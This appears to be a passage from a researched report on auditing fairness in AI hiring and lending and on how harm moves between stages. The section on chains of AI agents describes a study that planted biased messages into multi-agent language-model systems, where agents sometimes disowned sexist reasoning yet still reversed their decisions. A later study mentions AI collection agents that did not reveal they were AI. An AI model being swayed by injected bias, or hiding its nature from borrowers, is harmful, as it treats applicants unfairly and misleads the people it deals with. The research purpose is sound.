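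The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the New York State Comptroller examined its work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Applicants to those employers would not know that software had screened them, so they would have no reason to complain.

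Enforcement may become stricter. The law firm alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (WilmerHale, 2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a more aggressive approach under a new commissioner. The alert is about the department's work in general. Better enforcement of the hiring law would increase the number of audits without extending them to other stages.

### Bias passed along a chain of AI agents

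Employers can now link several AI agents, with one screening a résumé and passing its assessment to another. An auditor who tests each agent separately with unbiased information never sees how it responds to a biased assessment from the agent before it.

Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, tested this by planting biased messages among five copies of the same language model, connected in several arrangements. In a chain, each agent sees the case and the previous agent's decision and reasons, and the last agent decides. In a fully connected group, all five see each other's replies and decide by majority vote after three rounds. The agents predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend or would return to hospital within 30 days, with 1,000 cases per task. The researchers ran the cases normally, then again after replacing an agent's reply with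 "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, along with a stereotyped reason.

Fairness was measured as the gap between how often the system correctly answered "true" for men and for women. In a chain of agents, one planted reply changed this gap by up to 70 percentage points in the most susceptible model, Qwen3-8B. In the fully connected group, the largest change was 25 points, and it required planted replies from four of the five agents. Letting Qwen3-8B reason at length before answering reduced the effect. The planted bias had little effect on some models, and one tended to shift in the opposite direction.

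A planted reply usually had more influence near the end of a chain, where fewer agents remained to correct it. In one model, a reply planted at the first agent changed 17% of the later agents' decisions, while one planted at the fourth changed 30%.

The usual fairness measures missed some of the damage. With another model in a chain, a planted reply reversed up to 20% of the final decisions, but the gap between men and women barely moved because the reversals affected both sexes similarly or offset each other. An auditor who compared only group rates would have reported almost no effect. Reading the agents' explanations would not have been a reliable check either, because agents sometimes explicitly rejected the sexist reasoning and then reversed their decision anyway, for example by deciding that a woman's education was no longer enough evidence of a high income.

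Chataigner and colleagues suggest having agents decide independently before they see each other's answers, which should limit how far a biased message spreads. Their evidence applies only indirectly to real hiring. None of the tasks involved choosing job candidates, every agent did the same task, and the models were fairly small. The planted replies were also much cruder than the bias a screening tool would probably produce, so agents might have found them easier to recognise and resist. They cite an October 2026 experiment closer to hiring, in which Ganesh and colleagues introduced bias through the agents' instructions. The bias could persist in the agents' hiring decisions even after the researchers removed those instructions.

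## Harm after approval: servicing, hardship and collections

Researchers can usually follow job applicants to an offer within weeks or months, but a borrower may take years to repay a credit card and thirty years to repay a mortgage. A point-of-decision audit counts the loan's approval as a good outcome. Whether the loan helps the borrower depends on what happens later: the interest they pay, the help they get if they lose income, and what the lender does if they miss payments. An auditor who reviews last quarter's approvals cannot yet know any of this.

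### Extra approvals that lower a group's average score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how loan approvals change a group's credit scores. In their model, each applicant's score gives a chance p of repaying, and the lender approves everyone above a threshold. A borrower's score rises if they repay and falls by more if they default. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues used a gain of 75 points and a loss of 150, so the average effect of a loan on the borrower's score is:

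change in score = 75 × p − 150 × (1 − p)

A loan raises a borrower's credit score on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. A lender that earns $1 on a repaid loan and loses $4 on a default makes money on average only on people with more than an 80% chance of repaying. Someone with a 70% chance would therefore gain on average from a loan that the lender does not want to make. Someone with a 30% chance would probably end up with a lower score from the same loan.

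Suppose 10,000 people in group A and 1,000 in group B apply. In group A, 8,000 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 2,000 have a 30% chance. In group B, 300 have a 90% chance, 200 have a 70% chance and 500 have a 30% chance. A lender interested only in profit approves 80% of group A and 30% of group B. The table shows what happens if it keeps group A's approval rate at 80% and approves more of group B, starting with the people most likely to repay.

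| Share of group B approved | Adverse impact ratio | Loans repaid | Defaults | Change in group B's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.38 | 270 | 30 | +15.8 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 410 | 90 | +17.3 |
| 80% | 1.00 | 500 | 300 | −7.5 |

The first 200 extra loans help group B slightly. The next 300 lead to 210 defaults and leave the group's average score lower than if nobody had borrowed. An auditor who tests approvals would still give the lender a perfect result. A lender required to approve both groups at the same rate would choose this outcome, because it would lose more by cutting approvals in the much larger group A.

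Liu and colleagues call a fall in the group's average score active harm, and a rise smaller than a purely profit-seeking lender would have produced relative harm. A rule that approves the same share of would-be repayers in each group can also cause either kind. When they ran the model on US credit scores from 2003, equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score if a default cost the lender four times its profit on a repaid loan. If a default cost ten times that profit, the lender was stricter with everyone and the average did not fall.

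The model does not imply that lenders should approve fewer people. Liu and colleagues found that fairness rules work better when scores understate a group's reliability, as in the earlier example of people whose old credit limits were too low. If the last 300 people approved in group B really had a 70% chance of repaying, the group's average would rise by 19.5 points. The model also leaves out what people buy with the money. A car that gets someone to work for a year may help them more than a lower credit score hurts them.

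US lenders cannot legally set a separate threshold for each group, but the same arithmetic applies to anyone who gains approval when a lender lowers its threshold or changes its model. A developer can estimate the effect beforehand from records of what happened after earlier decisions. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes several methods that reweight those past outcomes to resemble the ones a new rule would produce. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) present a training method that lets the user set a tolerance, such as 5%. They prove that the method's chance of returning a model with an unfair long-term effect is below that tolerance. All these methods need records of the later outcome, which lenders have only for the people they approved.

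### Mortgage rates that diverge after the loan begins

US homeowners with a fixed-rate mortgage can usually refinance when market rates fall by taking out a new loan at the lower rate to pay off the old one. Gerardi, Willen and Zhang (2023), in *Mortgage prepayment, race, and monetary policy*, found that Black and Hispanic homeowners pay significantly higher mortgage rates than white and Asian homeowners, mainly because white and Asian borrowers are much more likely to refinance or move when rates fall.

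A 2021 version of the paper covers loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that guarantee a large share of US mortgages. Gerardi and colleagues found that between 2005 and 2020, Black borrowers paid interest rates almost half a percentage point higher than non-Hispanic white borrowers did, which is nearly $1,000 more a year on a $200,000 balance.

An auditor who compares interest rates only on the day the loans begin could miss most of the difference in what borrowers eventually pay. Suppose a lender charges every borrower 6%, and market rates then drop to 4%. If 60% of group A refinance but only 30% of group B do, group A's average rate falls to 4.8% and group B's to 5.4%. The pricing audit was correct when the auditor ran it, and the gap opened afterwards. The Boston Fed's summary of *Mortgage Prepayment, Race, and Monetary Policy* describes a calculation in which all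 borrowers start with the same rate, but Black and Hispanic borrowers still end up paying much higher rates because fewer of them refinance.

Refinancing requires a new application, so some of the gap comes from another lender's decision. Black and Hispanic borrowers have lower credit scores, incomes and home equity on average, which makes approval harder. Gerardi and colleagues held these factors constant and still found that Black and Hispanic borrowers refinanced less, though they could not say exactly why. One possible reason, suggested by the Philadelphia Fed's survey of delayed closings, is that a bad first experience discourages some people from applying again.

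The original lender has no general duty to offer a lower rate, but it can easily measure the gap between groups because it knows which customers pay well above the market rate and which of them have refinanced with it. It could send a simple offer to a random half of those who qualify and see whether the gap narrows.

### Hardship help and the Wells Fargo error

A borrower who falls behind on a mortgage can ask the servicer, the firm that collects the payments, for a loan modification. This changes the terms, for example by lowering the rate or spreading the debt over more years. Wells Fargo checked who qualified with software that overestimated the attorneys' fees in each foreclosure. Because the test included these fees, the bank rejected people who should have qualified.

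In August 2018 the bank disclosed that it had wrongly denied about 625 customers a modification or failed to offer them one, and that about 400 of them had lost their homes. It set aside $8 million for compensation, according to Finextra. That November it raised the figures to 870 customers and about 545 foreclosures, Fortune (2018) reported. The error had begun in March 2010, and the bank did not put new controls in place until the end of April 2018. Some of these customers might have lost their homes even with a modification.

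Wells Fargo or another lender had approved these mortgages long before, so no audit of the original lending decisions would have found the fault. An audit of the modification software might also have missed it, because an auditor who ran a regression controlling for the software's inputs would have treated the inflated fees as correct and concluded that the bank applied its rule consistently. To catch the error, someone had to compare the fees in the software with the attorneys' actual bills.

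Hardship help can also be unequal across groups when every servicer treats its own customers alike. US borrowers usually cannot choose their servicer, because lenders and investors sell the right to collect payments. Suppose one servicer helps 80% of the people who ask and another helps 40%, regardless of group. Of 1,000 people in group A who ask for help, 700 have the more generous servicer and 300 have the other. For group B, the split is reversed. As a result, 680 people in group A get help and 520 in group B, a ratio of 0.76. An auditor who examined either servicer alone would report a ratio of 1.00, because each servicer helps both groups at the same rate.

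### Credit Acceptance

Credit Acceptance, a Michigan company, finances cars for people with poor credit through a network of dealers. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025 describes programmes that let dealers sell to customers "regardless of their credit history". Almost 80% of the loans the company took on that year went to people with a credit score below 650 or none at all.

The dealer agrees a price with the customer, enters the customer's details into Credit Acceptance's software, and learns how much the company will pay for the loan contract. The company bases that amount partly on its own score, a forecast of how much it will collect on the loan. In a motion to dismiss a lawsuit, Credit Acceptance (2023) stated that it does not use the score to decide whether to approve a customer, and that the score does not affect the contract's terms.

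If the company accepts nearly everyone, as its offer to dealers implies, an approval audit will produce a ratio close to 1.00 for any two groups. But the company generally rejects a loan if the payments would exceed 25% of the customer's gross monthly income, according to American Banker's *CFPB lawsuit seen as warning shot to subprime auto lenders*, so approval rates could still differ between groups with different incomes.

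In January 2023, the CFPB and New York's attorney general sued a subprime auto lender, alleging that it made loans it knew people could not afford and predicted it would not collect the full amount on almost 4 in 10 of its loans, according to Mother Jones' *New York Teams Up With the Feds to Sue Subprime Auto King* (2023). About 1.9 million people borrowed through the company between November 2015 and April 2021, and the agencies say most of its borrowers fell behind on payments. The company repossessed more than 25% of the cars it financed nationally and 44% of those in New York.

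A lender can profit from a loan that fails if it pays the dealer little enough for it. Suppose a customer borrows $12,000 and the company expects to collect $9,000 from payments, the sale of the repossessed car and court judgments. If it pays the dealer $6,000, it makes $3,000 before costs even if the customer defaults. The agencies alleged that dealers inflated car prices under this system, so the extra cost of the credit appeared in the price of the car. A pricing audit would probably have missed it too, because in New York the company typically disclosed interest rates just below the state's 25% limit, which leaves little variation to compare.

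Borrowers could still owe money after losing their cars. The agencies alleged that the average sale of a repossessed car covered only 29% of what the borrower still owed, according to *Government drops cases against 'predatory' financial firms*, a 2025 Washington Post story in the Daily Herald. The company files hundreds of lawsuits against borrowers every month. One Illinois mechanic borrowed $18,493 at 25% interest for a car whose engine failed seven months later. He gave the car back, and a judge ordered him to pay the remaining $13,548.

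Credit Acceptance denied wrongdoing. In its motion, the company argued that it had no contact with customers until they had signed, and that dealers set the prices and sold the add-on products, such as service contracts. It also pointed out that no law requires car lenders to consider whether a borrower can afford to repay, although such rules exist for mortgages and credit cards. The law bars the CFPB from regulating car dealers, so it could pursue the lender but not the dealers who, according to the lender, made the disputed decisions.

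The CFPB withdrew from the lawsuit against Credit Acceptance in April 2025, leaving New York as the only plaintiff and limiting the case to customers there, according to American Banker's *CFPB drops suit against auto lender Credit Acceptance*. On 17 September 2026 the company reached a $710 million settlement with 40 states and Washington, D.C., which also ended the New York lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Credit Acceptance Reaches $710M Predatory Auto Lending Settlement With Most States* (2026). It will forgive $634 million of debt, pay borrowers $60 million and pay a penalty of about $15 million. The debt relief goes to more than 55,000 people, or roughly $11,500 each. That number of people is equivalent to only about 3% of the 1.9 million borrowers in the original complaint. The company did not admit fault, so the claims about its conduct remain allegations.

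The case also shows a limit of the model by Liu and colleagues. They assume that the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to make a profit than the borrower needs for their score to rise on average, so a lender that only seeks profit never lowers a group's average score. That assumption fails if the lender can recover most of its money after a default. Suppose a default in the earlier example costs the lender 25 cents instead of $4. The lender would then make money on anyone with more than a 20% chance of repaying, and would approve everyone in both groups. The adverse impact ratio would be 1.00, and group B's average score would fall by 24 points even without a fairness rule.

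### AI callers and chatbots

Lenders also use AI to call people who have missed a payment. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied these calls in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, using a randomised experiment and a comparison of borrowers just either side of a cut-off. AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting people to repay. Replacing the AI with human callers six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people. They were also more likely to miss later payments.

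*Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports the opposite result in some conditions, based on two field experiments with a loan-collection firm. AI agents that did not reveal they were AI expressed the required emotions more accurately than human staff, and collected 49% to 94% more when the emotion suited the situation. The two studies' results may differ because of the software, the scripts or the length of the follow-up. Only the first study measured borrowers' payments a year later, when the effects of a badly handled call would show up.

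Both studies mainly measure how much money the lender gets back, so a caller who persuades someone to skip the rent and pay the card counts as a success. An auditor concerned with harm would also record whether borrowers got a repayment plan they could keep to, whether they fell behind on other bills, and whether they complained. An average over all borrowers could hide a gap between groups, for example if the AI misunderstands some accents more often and treats those borrowers as unwilling to pay.

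Similarly, a model that gives fair loan recommendations may still handle hardship requests badly when used as a customer service chatbot. A lender can test for this by adapting the matched enquiries used to test sales assistants, starting from past requests by customers who qualified for help. It should vary the style of English as well as the name, and count how often the chatbot starts the right process. A low count for every group would point to a fault that affects everyone, as the Wells Fargo error apparently did.

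### Which harms differ by group

Researchers have measured only some of these harms by group. The table also includes the Apple Card disputes.

| Harm | What the figures compare | Gap between groups measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher mortgage rates after the loan begins | Homeowners by race and ethnicity | Yes |
| Wrongly refused modifications at Wells Fargo | Nothing; the bank counted affected customers | No |
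| Repossessions and debts at Credit Acceptance | New York with the whole country | No |
| Missed payments after AI collection calls | AI callers with human callers | No |
| Late answers to Apple Card disputes | Nothing; the CFPB counted late cases | No |

The evidence of unequal harm after approval is therefore strongest for refinancing. In the other cases, the evidence shows that customers suffered serious harm, which is a reason to audit these stages but does not prove discrimination.

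Harm that a firm spreads evenly among its customers can still fall more heavily on one group. Credit Acceptance's borrowers had a median income of $35,000 and a median credit score of 546, according to the CFPB's complaint. If people in group B are twice as likely as people in group A to borrow from such a lender, they are twice as likely to have a car repossessed by it, even if it repossesses cars from both groups at the same rate. An auditor would need data on who borrows from which lender to detect this disparity.

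### The borrower's circumstances or the lender's conduct

Lenders can object, often correctly, that people fall behind because they lose a job, get ill or divorce, none of which the lender causes. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, the type of caller changed the amount repaid after a year by only 1%, so other factors mostly determined repayment. Differences in income, credit scores and home equity also explain part of the refinancing gap.

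The same experiment randomly assigned borrowers to AI or human callers, so the two groups had much the same circumstances on average, and a lasting difference in repayment must come from the calls. Lenders that cannot run an experiment can use a weaker version of the method, similar to the one Baron and colleagues used in Michigan. If a call centre assigns hardship requests to staff in rotation, an auditor can compare how often each staff member grants help to similar customers. A wide spread would mean that a customer's result depends partly on who handles the request.

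The harm is easier to attribute in the Wells Fargo case. The bank may not have caused its customers' difficulties, but it acknowledged that they qualified for help and that its own software had denied them that help.

Credit Acceptance is the hardest case. Its score is a forecast based largely on the borrower's circumstances, and the company can fairly argue that predicting a default is different from causing one. It also argues that its customers need cars to get to work and often cannot borrow elsewhere. But the price of the car and the add-on products determine how much a customer owes, and a larger debt is harder to repay. In one example from the court papers, a mother of two who earned $950 a month received a loan with payments of $260 a month, or 27% of her income, which was above the company's usual limit. The company repossessed her car twice.

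The settlement may help to show whether high car prices contributed to repossessions. For seven years, the company must cap the price of cars for certain customers at 109% of their retail book value, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces $694 Million Multistate Settlement With Subprime Auto Lender* (2026). For certain risky loans made since December 2025, it must also cancel 95% of the debt if the loan fails quickly, and it cannot sue those borrowers. An auditor could compare how repossessions changed after the price cap for customers under it and for customers outside it with similar incomes and credit scores. If repossessions fell much further for customers under the cap, the old prices were probably part of the cause.

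## When a fix at one stage moves harm to another

The settlement with Credit Acceptance caps the price of cars for certain customers, which should leave them owing less. But the company could respond by financing fewer of those customers, and some might then have no way to get to work. The cap would have reduced harm in collections and added some at the decision stage. This would be displacement, a rise in harm at one stage caused by a change at another.

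Harm can move to another step of a process when a rule covers only one. The people running the process still have the same aims, such as a certain profit or a workforce without criminal convictions, and they can pursue them at the steps they still control. They need not be acting in bad faith. For example, a bank manager who loses fee income may conclude that small accounts no longer cover their costs.

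### How to recognise displacement

Harm that appears at one stage soon after a fix at another was not necessarily moved there by the fix. It may have existed already, like the Apple Card's late dispute letters, which began before New York opened its inquiry. It may also come from an unrelated trend, such as rising prices, or from a change in who reaches the later stage.

Suppose a lender charges wrongful fees to 5% of customers with regular incomes and 20% of those with irregular incomes, because its billing system handles irregular payments badly. In group B, it has 800 customers with regular incomes and 200 with irregular ones, so 80 of the 1,000 pay wrongful fees, or 8%. The lender then simplifies its application form, and its customers in group B grow to 900 with regular incomes and 600 with irregular ones. Now 165 of the 1,500 pay wrongful fees, or 11%. The billing fault harms more people,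 which is a good reason to fix it, but the lender treats each kind of customer as it did before.

To rule out a trend, researchers look for similar firms or people whom the fix did not affect, and calculate:

effect of the fix = (change where the fix applied) − (change where it did not)

If banks under a new cap on overdraft fees raise their monthly account fee from $5 to $8, while other banks raise theirs from $5 to $7, the cap accounts for only $1 of the $3 increase. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences. It assumes that without the cap, both groups of banks would have raised their monthly fees by the same amount. Researchers check this by looking at whether the two groups' fees moved together before the cap.

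When the harm is a price, researchers can also calculate the share that moved:

offset = rise in other charges ÷ fall in the charge that the rule limits

If the cap saves the average customer $4 a month in overdraft fees but adds $1 to the account fee, the increase offsets 25% of the savings. If it offset 100%, customers as a whole would save nothing, although some would pay less and others more.

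A convincing test therefore needs data on both stages from before and after the fix, a way to compare similar cases, and a comparison group. Few studies have all of these, but the four examples below come close in different ways.

### Criminal-record questions on job application forms

Many US employers used to ask about criminal records on the application form. "Ban the box" laws make them wait until later in the hiring process. *Ban-the-Box Laws* (Kaestner and Wang, 2024) cites a count of 37 states and 150 cities and counties that had adopted some version by 2021. Lawmakers wanted to help people with records, and many also hoped to reduce unemployment among Black men, who are more likely to have one.

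Employers who cannot see whether an applicant has a criminal record may guess from the applicant's race, which economists call statistical discrimination. The made-up employer in this table calls back 20% of applicants without a record and nobody with one. After the law bans the question about records, it calls back 20% of group A but only 10% of group B, because it fears hidden records.

| | Group A | Group B | B's rate ÷ A's rate |
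|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Have a record | 100 | 300 | |
| Callbacks with the question | 180 | 140 | 0.78 |
| Callbacks without the question | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |

The form used to screen out 10% of group A and 30% of group B, and now it screens out nobody. An auditor who tested only the form would see its adverse impact ratio improve from 0.78 to 1.00. But about 30 people in group B with records gain callbacks, and 70 without records lose theirs.

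Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, tested whether real employers behave like this. They sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after bans took effect there, and randomly varied the applicants' race and criminal history. While employers could ask about records, they called white applicants slightly more often than otherwise identical Black applicants. After the bans, that gap became more than four times larger, according to the University of Michigan's *Starr and Agan find that 'ban the box' laws may increase employment discrimination*. Because the researchers invented the applicants, a change in who applied cannot explain the result.

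The experiment measured only callbacks, so it cannot show whether fewer Black men got jobs. In *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, Doleac and Hansen (2020) compared employment in places that adopted the laws at different times. In their working paper, *Does "Ban the Box" Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, they estimated that the laws reduced employment by 3.4 percentage points (5.1%) among young, low-skilled Black men and by 2.3 points (2.9%) among young, low-skilled Hispanic men. According to Kreuze's summary for PBS, the effect was larger when unemployment was high, and employment rose for older low-skilled Black men and highly educated Black women.

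*Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (Burton and Wasser, 2025) cast doubt on the employment result. Burton and Wasser found that the earlier study had miscoded some of the laws, so they corrected the errors and reran the analysis on two government surveys. In the Current Population Survey, the estimates barely changed. In the American Community Survey, which is much larger and so better able to detect an effect of that size, the laws no longer had a statistically significant effect. Burton and Wasser could not fully explain why the surveys disagree.

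Kaestner and Wang extended the Current Population Survey analysis to 2019. They estimated that the laws reduced employment among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a four-year degree by 3 to 4 percentage points up to 2014 and raised it by 2 points afterwards. Over the whole period, the estimated effect was a statistically insignificant fall of 2 points. The early fall came mainly from places where the law covered only state government jobs. Because those are a small share of all jobs, Kaestner and Wang think an effect that large is implausible and may be spurious. They also acknowledge that they could not always tell which law covered a person, which pushes estimates towards zero.

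The evidence that the bans moved discrimination to the callback is therefore strong, at least for the employers in the experiment, but the evidence that they reduced Black men's employment is weak. The bans could have moved discrimination without reducing employment, because men whom one employer ignores may find work with another, and some employers may never have changed what they did. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey in Minneapolis–St Paul in which 21% of businesses still had the banned question on their forms in 2016. They also cite research suggesting that 40% to 60% of employers are willing to hire people with records, so the question may have excluded fewer people than lawmakers feared.

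Some versions of the law also cover what happens after the callback. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, distinguish a "screening ban", which delays the question until the employer has made a conditional offer, from a "use prohibition", which stops the employer from withdrawing that offer over a record unrelated to the job. At one large employer, they found that applicants with records were no more likely to pass the final background check after the policies took effect. They also found modest evidence that the employer hired fewer people with certain convictions. Weiss and colleagues suggest that the employer may have started to rely more on other criteria correlated with having a record.

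Researchers have found similar effects from other limits on what employers can know. According to EconoFact, bans on checking applicants' credit history reduced Black job-seekers' rate of finding work by 7% to 16%. Conversely, allowing employers to test for drugs raised the employment of low-skilled Black men by 7% to 30%, presumably because some employers had been using race as a guide to drug use.

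These findings do not settle whether to ban the question. Zatz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues on the blog OnLabor that critics of the laws misplace the blame. He says they take employers' racial profiling as given and so let employers "take hostages", when the law should forbid both profiling and the exclusion of people with records. However, governments have struggled to enforce the ban on racial discrimination in hiring. Agan and Starr reach a fairly similar conclusion. They suggest combining bans on the question with better enforcement or with incentives such as larger tax credits for hiring people with records, and say that the bans alone should not be seen as a way to reduce racial gaps in employment.

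### Caps on overdraft fees

When a customer tries to spend more than their account holds, the bank can cover the payment and charge an overdraft fee, or refuse the payment. US banks and credit unions get about three-quarters of their overdraft and refused-payment fees from the 9% of customers who overdraw at least ten times a year. Capping the overdraft fee should help those customers, but it may also make banks less interested in people who are likely to overdraw.

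Dlugosz, Melzer and Morgan (2021), in *Who Pays the Price?*, studied what happened when some banks no longer had to obey state caps on overdraft fees. Alaska, Illinois, Missouri and Tennessee had such caps. In 2001 the federal regulator of national banks clarified that national banks, which hold a federal charter, did not have to follow state limits, while banks with a state charter still did. The researchers compared national banks with other banks, in the four states and elsewhere, before and after the change. This removes any trend that affected all national banks and any trend that affected all banks in those states.

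National banks in the four states raised their overdraft fees by about $1.72, or 9%, relative to the others. The share offering overdrafts rose by 18 percentage points. They also cut the minimum balance needed to avoid a monthly charge by more than 30%, and did not raise the charge. The share of cheques that banks returned for lack of funds fell by about 15%.

The share of low-income households with a current account rose by 4.8 points relative to other states, from a base of about 44%. Higher-income households showed no significant change. If the caps had been keeping those low-income households from opening accounts, they had moved the harm from servicing back to account opening. An auditor who checked overdraft fees under the caps would have found lower fees but missed the people without accounts, because a bank has no records of them.

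An account with expensive overdrafts may not help a poor household. The researchers checked whether new customers gave up their accounts after seeing the fees. Low-income households in the four states became less likely to lose an account, and the gain in ownership had grown to 8.3 points by 2003. Credit bureau records from low-income areas showed no rise in debt or missed payments, but payday lenders do not report to that bureau, so their loans would not have appeared.

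The study has weaknesses. Only four states had caps, so other changes in those states could explain part of the rise in accounts. The survey of overdraft fees included only 107 observations of national bank branches in those states. The number of cheques that banks returned was already falling somewhat before 2001. The study also looked at caps being lifted, so using its results to predict the effect of a new cap means assuming that banks would do the same things in reverse.

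Dlugosz and colleagues say the effect on people who already had accounts is unclear, since they may pay less per overdraft under a cap but more in other charges. On the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, they also reject the conclusion that high overdraft fees are good for customers, and suggest that competition and clearer prices might lower fees without the side effects. Palmer (2022), in *Who Pays the Price?*, a conference discussion of their study, notes that people rarely compare overdraft fees when they choose a bank and seldom switch afterwards, so competition may do little to lower the fees.

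### The UK ban on charging loyal insurance customers more

Many UK home and car insurers used to offer new customers a low price and then raise it at each annual renewal. They looked for the people least likely to switch and charged them more, a practice known as price walking. Since 1 January 2022, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, has barred insurers from quoting renewing customers more than they would charge the same people as new customers. The rule also covers related add-on products, and a separate rule makes it easier to stop a policy from renewing automatically.

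*An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies* (Chan, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025), a study by FCA economists, assesses the change using about a tenth of the policies at 16 home and 13 motor insurers from 2019 to early 2024. The table shows the average yearly price.

| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
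| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

The price gap between new and existing customers almost halved in home insurance but grew from £21 to £109 in motor insurance. Chan and colleagues count both changes as successes. Existing motor customers make fewer or cheaper claims on average, so they were overpaying before the ban even though they paid about the same as new customers.

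Average prices rose in both markets, but repair costs and general inflation were also rising fast. Every insurer had to follow the rule, so the economists had no unaffected firms to compare. They instead measured how steeply prices had risen with each year of loyalty in each group of policies before the ban. Insurers had to change their pricing more for groups with steeper increases. Comparing the groups suggests that the ban lowered the average motor premium by £6.63 a year, with a plausible range of £0.68 to £12.59. The estimate for home insurance was not statistically significant.

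Customers who switched every year were likely to lose from the ban, and the FCA expected this. It hoped that competition for new customers would limit the price increases. The economists cannot say who the switchers are, because their data describe policies and not people's circumstances. Some may be bargain hunters who can afford to pay more. Others may be poor households that relied on the low first-year price.

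If the harm moved from price to quality, it would be harder to see, because customers mostly discover the limits of a policy when they make a claim. So the evaluation also looked at what the policies covered. Average claim payments and the share of policies with common features, such as legal cover or a hire car, stayed stable. But the compulsory excess, the part of a claim that customers must pay themselves, rose on motor policies. The price comparison site Go.Compare also reported that the number of "essentials" car policies, which cost less and cover less, had almost tripled since the ban.

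Chan and colleagues found the evidence on quality inconclusive. A quarter of the insurers in their sample sold no essentials policies, and two had introduced them before the ban, so the sample could easily miss a wider shift. The cost of living was also rising, which would have increased demand for cheap cover anyway. Fairer Finance, a consumer research firm, disagrees, calling it "strange" that the FCA would not link its rule to this loss of cover. The FCA has an interest in its policy's success, although it published the figures that its critics use.

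An insurer could also keep price walking without breaking the wording of the rule. The economists describe "brand cycling", in which an insurer sells cheap policies under one brand until it has plenty of customers, raises that brand's price for everyone, and then attracts new customers with a cheaper second brand. Each brand charges new and renewing customers the same price, but loyal customers of the older brand still pay more than new customers of the second. The economists say regulators have to judge each case individually, and they don't say how many insurers do this.

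When the FCA published the evaluation, it also told insurers to improve how they handle claims (*Premium hikes driven by claims costs, but insurers told to improve claims handling*, 2025). Poor claims handling is a harm at a later stage, but the FCA did not attribute it to the pricing rule. Without figures on how insurers treated similar claims before 2022, we can't tell whether the problem is new or an old one the regulator has just noticed.

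### Fee limits on US credit cards

Bankers and critics of regulation often warn that limiting one fee will only lead lenders to raise another. The Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure (CARD) Act of 2009 let economists test this claim. From February 2010, card issuers could charge a fee for going over the credit limit only if the customer had agreed to it in advance. Limits on late fees followed in August.

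The law covered consumer cards but not small business cards, which banks market in much the same way and also approve based on the owner's personal credit score. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues compared the two in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using data on 160 million accounts at the eight largest US banks. Fees, interest and balances on the two kinds of card had moved together before the law.

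For borrowers with credit scores below 660, fees fell by 5.3% of the average balance, or about $58 a year per account. Across all borrowers, fees fell by 1.6% of balances, which would be worth $11.9 billion a year if it held for the whole US market. The savings were not quite stable, because banks could charge a higher late fee to a customer who had already paid late in the previous six months. By November 2010, a $35 late fee was more common than a $25 one.

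Interest charges did not rise to compensate. The best estimate of the offset was about zero, and the researchers could rule out an offset above 61% with 95% confidence. Even at that limit, a borrower with a low score would have kept about $22 of the $58. Banks could not easily raise rates on existing customers, because the law required 45 days' notice and restricted increases in the first year. The researchers therefore also checked new accounts separately, where banks had more freedom, and found no rise in interest big enough to cancel the savings.

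They also checked whether banks lent less. Credit limits for borrowers with low scores hardly changed relative to business cards, although the data could not exclude a cut of up to 26%. The number of new accounts showed no difference, but that estimate was too imprecise to exclude a meaningful fall. Banks seem to have absorbed the loss, since their total income from these borrowers fell by about as much as the fees did.

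The finding is unusual. Dlugosz and colleagues list seven other studies of legal limits on the price of credit, all of which found that lenders offered less credit. Agarwal and colleagues had only about two years of data after the law, so they could not see whether banks later left the market or invested less in it. They also cite research on another US rule that capped the fees banks receive from shops when customers pay by debit card, which found that banks recovered about 30% of the lost revenue elsewhere.

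### What seems to decide whether harm moves

The cases differ in what firms could still change and in who would have paid for it.

| Rule | What remained open to firms | Who would bear the cost | Did harm move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No criminal-record question on job forms | Whom to call back | Black applicants without records | Yes for callbacks; doubtful for employment |
| Caps on overdraft fees | Refusing overdrafts; higher minimum balances | Low-income people without accounts | Probably |
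| UK ban on dearer insurance renewals | New customers' prices; excesses; cheaper policies | New customers; people who claim | Prices for new customers rose, as expected; loss of cover unproven |
| US limits on credit card fees | Interest rates, within limits; whom to accept | Borrowers with low credit scores | No sign in about two years |

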